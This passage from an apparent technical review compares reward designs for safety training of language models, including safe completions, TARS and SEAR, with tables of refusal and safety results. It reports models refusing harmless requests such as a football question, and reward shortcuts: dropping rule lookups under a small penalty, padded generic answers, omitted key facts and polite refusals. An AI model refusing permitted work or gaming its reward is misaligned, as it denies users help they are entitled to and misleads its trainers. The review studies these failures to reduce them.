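|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets little reward because it is so unhelpful. A higher safety score can't offset this, since s is capped at 1. With an uncapped cost, the refusal would keep gaining reward as its cost fell further below zero.

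The product also makes helpful answers less vulnerable to false alarms. With these scores, general guidance gets a higher reward than a bare refusal unless the guidance's safety score falls below about 0.17.

However, multiplication still lets helpfulness offset harm. Yuan and colleagues aim to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but in the table the guidance with a borderline detail scores slightly higher than the guidance that fully complies. Whether this happens in training depends on how sharply the safety score falls for minor violations.

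OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Under its earlier policy on illicit behaviour, a request for instructions in wrongdoing was grounds for refusal. The new one is based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

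### Safe completions against refusal training

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

They evaluated all four on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1, safety education 2, a partial answer or useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4.

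In the controlled experiment, safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, although it declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones.

The controlled model's helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on malicious prompts. This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because a model can move from 1 to 2 on the scale by adding some safety education to a justified refusal. The gains were statistically significant but small on benign prompts and those with unclear intent, which matter more for over-refusal.

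For the human evaluation, the researchers chose 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Responses judged safe | 85% | 90% |
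| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. The share of responses in the lowest safety category fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The reviewers weren't applying the policy used in training, so their judgements are stronger evidence than the automatic safety scores.

Unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction, so GPT-5's greater capability probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

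These prompts included some that only sounded dangerous. In the controlled experiment, safe completions raised average helpfulness on the whole set by about 0.5 points without lowering safety. That is encouraging, but the average covers both benign and dangerous prompts, so it could have risen because refusals became more informative, even if the model refused just as many harmless questions.

The controlled experiment supports safe-completion training as a whole. It doesn't show how much the product formula contributed, because the two models also learned from different example responses in the first stage. Training both models on the same examples and changing only the reward would measure the formula's contribution.

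### Mixing in prompts that deserve an answer

A reward for helpfulness can keep a model from refusing harmless prompts only if training includes such prompts. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found this when they trained a model to reason about harmful prompts with a reward for safety alone. The reward quickly levelled off, responses became much shorter and the model started refusing harmless requests.

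One such request was "How do I shoot a goal in football?" After reasoning that instructions could be risky, the model deflected by saying it was there to promote respectful interactions and inviting the user to ask about football. A more extreme case involved a model whose first-stage training data included some examples with empty reasoning. That model skipped the reasoning and simply refused the question.

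Kim and colleagues' solution, called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), uses a different reward for each kind of prompt. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool scores the final answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and hate. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

- 1 if m is below 0.1
- 1 − m otherwise

The threshold works much like a capped cost. A safe answer that scores 0.08 gets the same reward as a refusal that scores 0.01. Kim and colleagues chose the threshold to give the model more freedom to explore.

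On harmless prompts, a general preference model scores how well the response completes the task. Half of these prompts are ordinary instructions and half are borderline prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench. With either reward, a response receives no reward if it lacks the required reasoning format.

The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and briefly trained it to imitate reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts. They then used 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, with the harmful share ranging from 10% to 90%. They measured safety by attacking each model with four methods designed to extract harmful answers, and measured refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts.

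TARS gave a better balance of safety and compliance than supervised training, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning without reasoning on the same prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts in the training mix made the model safer, but also made it refuse more and reason less.

Kim and colleagues also tested the main choices separately:

- Leaving out the borderline prompts raised refusals without making the model safer. Ordinary instructions were therefore not enough, which fits Xue and colleagues' results.
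- Using the general preference model as the reward on harmful prompts gave a similar trade-off to mixing in harmless prompts with separate rewards. Mixing covered a wider range of trade-offs, so it let developers choose a safer model if they accepted more refusals.
- Training longer and at a higher learning rate in the first stage made the model less varied in its responses, and reinforcement learning then produced a worse trade-off. This supports the view that the optimiser needs to sample good answers before it can reinforce them.

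TARS discourages refusals of harmless prompts much better than it encourages safe help with harmful ones. On a harmful prompt, a bare refusal and a constructive answer can both earn the maximum reward of 1. Someone must also sort the prompts in advance, and if a harmless prompt were put in the wrong group, the model would not be rewarded for the usefulness of its answer.

### Harmful reasoning before a safe answer

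*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that reasoning often just justifies a refusal the model has already chosen. Its method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), keeps the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which the paper says is meant to prevent "collapse into strict refusals as a safe answer".

On harmful prompts, SEAR rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and then giving a safe answer. The idea is that a model that can examine a dangerous interpretation and still answer safely has less need to refuse whenever one comes up. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of the scores from a general reward model and a language-model judge.

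The first version combined the two safety rewards and applied the total to the whole response. The model's reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. The final version rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, which largely prevented this.

The researchers combined safety under attack and compliance on three sets of borderline prompts into a single score, where 1 is perfect. SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930. A reproduction of TARS at the same size, trained with only the answer's safety reward, scored 0.892, and a TARS model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

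The score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates:

score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

This scoring method slightly favours unbalanced results. A model that is 90% safe and 90% compliant scores 0.900, while one that is 100% safe and 80% compliant scores about 0.906. A model that is perfectly safe because it always refuses still scores 0.707. SEAR's higher score is therefore good evidence of a better overall balance, but it isn't possible to tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

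### An explicit reward for compliance

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards compliance directly. Its method lets a model determine when it needs to look up safety rules in a document that lists 107 of them in 21 categories. The model first learns from examples with and without lookups, then goes through reinforcement learning.

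Qwen3Guard, the guard model behind the Qwen Team's experiment, supplies the main rewards:

| Response | Harmful prompt | Harmless but sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe compliance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe compliance | 0 | 1.0 |

These totals leave out penalties for faulty lookups, invented rules and bad formatting. On a harmless prompt, compliance earns 1 point more than refusal, so a safe answer has a clear advantage. The last row is the sum of the published rewards. If the guard wrongly labels a good answer to a harmless prompt as unsafe, the answer still earns more than a refusal, provided the guard correctly labels it as compliance.

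On harmful prompts, however, the reward for compliance doesn't apply, so a constructive answer and a bare refusal earn the same reward if both are safe. This makes the method more like TARS than safe-completion training, which rewards indirect help even when the model has to decline.

Wang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models. Training raised the share of safe responses on the safety benchmarks from between 66% and 74% to about 99%. Average over-refusal across five benchmarks stayed at about 6% for the smallest and largest models and fell from 5.1% to 4.3% for the middle one. Such a large safety gain without more over-refusal on average is a strong result, but the same guard supplied the rewards and judged the responses. The Qwen Team avoided this overlap in its final tests.

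The method also adjusts training so that frequent lookups don't crowd out direct answers. This mainly improved performance on general reasoning tests. It doesn't explain the low refusal rate. In the smallest model, the ordinary algorithm with the same rewards produced less over-refusal, at 4.4% compared with 6.0%.

### Compliance on familiar prompts

Averaging the refusal rates hides a difference between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues took all their harmless but sensitive training prompts from OR-Bench, and refusals on that benchmark's hardest prompts fell sharply. Refusals rose in every model on the harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest, another over-refusal benchmark.

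| Benchmark | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hardest prompts | 19.8% → 6.0% | 15.1% → 5.2% | 15.6% → 7.3% |
| XSTest | 3.2% → 7.6% | 3.2% → 5.6% | 3.6% → 7.2% |
| OKTest | 5.3% → 9.7% | 5.3% → 7.0% | 7.3% → 9.7% |

The increases are small in absolute terms. The 4B model refused 11 more of 250 XSTest prompts after training, and Wang and colleagues ran each evaluation only once. But the same pattern in three models suggests that training taught them to comply with one kind of borderline prompt while making them more cautious about others.

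Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar prompts. After learning from examples, but before reinforcement learning, the 4B model refused 47.2% of the OR-Bench prompts and 13.6% of the XSTest prompts. Reinforcement learning cut these rates by 87% and 44%, respectively, but did not fully undo the caution that the earlier stage had introduced.

Results for TARS were similar. Its borderline training prompts came from OR-Bench, and including them reduced refusals on XSTest. Together, these results suggest that training on borderline prompts limits over-refusal on other benchmarks but may not prevent it. Developers should therefore test on borderline prompts from sources not used in training.

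### When a small penalty becomes a strong incentive

Wang and colleagues also observed a shortcut in how their model used the safety rules when they tried deducting 0.1 points each time it consulted them on a harmless prompt. They hoped the penalty would make the model more selective, but in fewer than 50 training steps it stopped consulting the rules on these prompts altogether.

The way the algorithm scales rewards probably explains why such a small penalty had so large an effect. The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the four that include a lookup get a reward of 1.4 and the other four get 1.5. The average is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the scaled rewards are −1 with a lookup and +1 without. A penalty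 of 1 point instead of 0.1 would give the same scaled rewards.

The same scaling could encourage refusals. If every response in a group is safe but the refusals score slightly safer, scaling makes the incentive to refuse as strong as if the difference were large. TARS uses this kind of algorithm, but its threshold removes many of these differences by giving the same reward to all answers with a moderation score below 0.1. SEAR's published reward for a safe answer has no threshold, which could make it more vulnerable, although its results show no sign of a collapse into refusal.

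### Padding, omissions and polite refusals

There is less evidence for three other shortcuts. The first is long, generic advice that a helpfulness judge might reward for looking thorough. Kim and colleagues present TARS's answer to the football question as a success. The answer has eight headed sections, including one on ethics, and recommends visualisation, fitness training and post-match rest. It also gives a player who wants to score the absurd advice not to aim for the back of the net, claiming that referees penalise such attempts.

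A refusal detector would rightly count this answer as compliance, so the refusal rate doesn't measure padding. But this answer is only one example, and the reward may not have caused its padding. Before reinforcement learning, the same model gave a ten-section answer to a question about payday loans. Comparing the usefulness and length of many answers before and after training would show whether the reward made padding more common.

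A model could also learn to leave out the most important part of an answer. In the earlier example about cleaning products, suppose an answer that names the dangerous combinations scores 1 for helpfulness, but the safety model gives it only 0.5 because it contains chemical details. Its reward under safe-completion training is then 0.5. A vaguer answer about opening windows and reading labels, which scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, gets a reward of 0.6. Training would therefore favour the vaguer answer, even though it doesn't tell the user to keep bleach and ammonia apart.

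This shortcut is inferred from the formula, and the available results count somewhat against it. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled experiment, average helpfulness on benign prompts rose slightly, which would be unlikely if omissions had become widespread. Still, omissions on a few subjects could go undetected in an average, and a judge may not detect a missing fact without information about which facts matter.

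Safe-completion training risks encouraging polite refusals because it rewards indirect help even when the request is harmless. If a polite refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a full answer has a score of 1, the refusal earns more reward when the full answer's safety score is below 0.6. A bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 earns more only when the full answer's safety score is below 0.1.

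Yuan and colleagues' results don't establish how often this happens, because their average helpfulness scores don't distinguish polite refusals from partial answers. Developers could reduce the incentive by giving indirect help less credit on prompts they know are harmless, which would require labelling the prompts, as TARS does.
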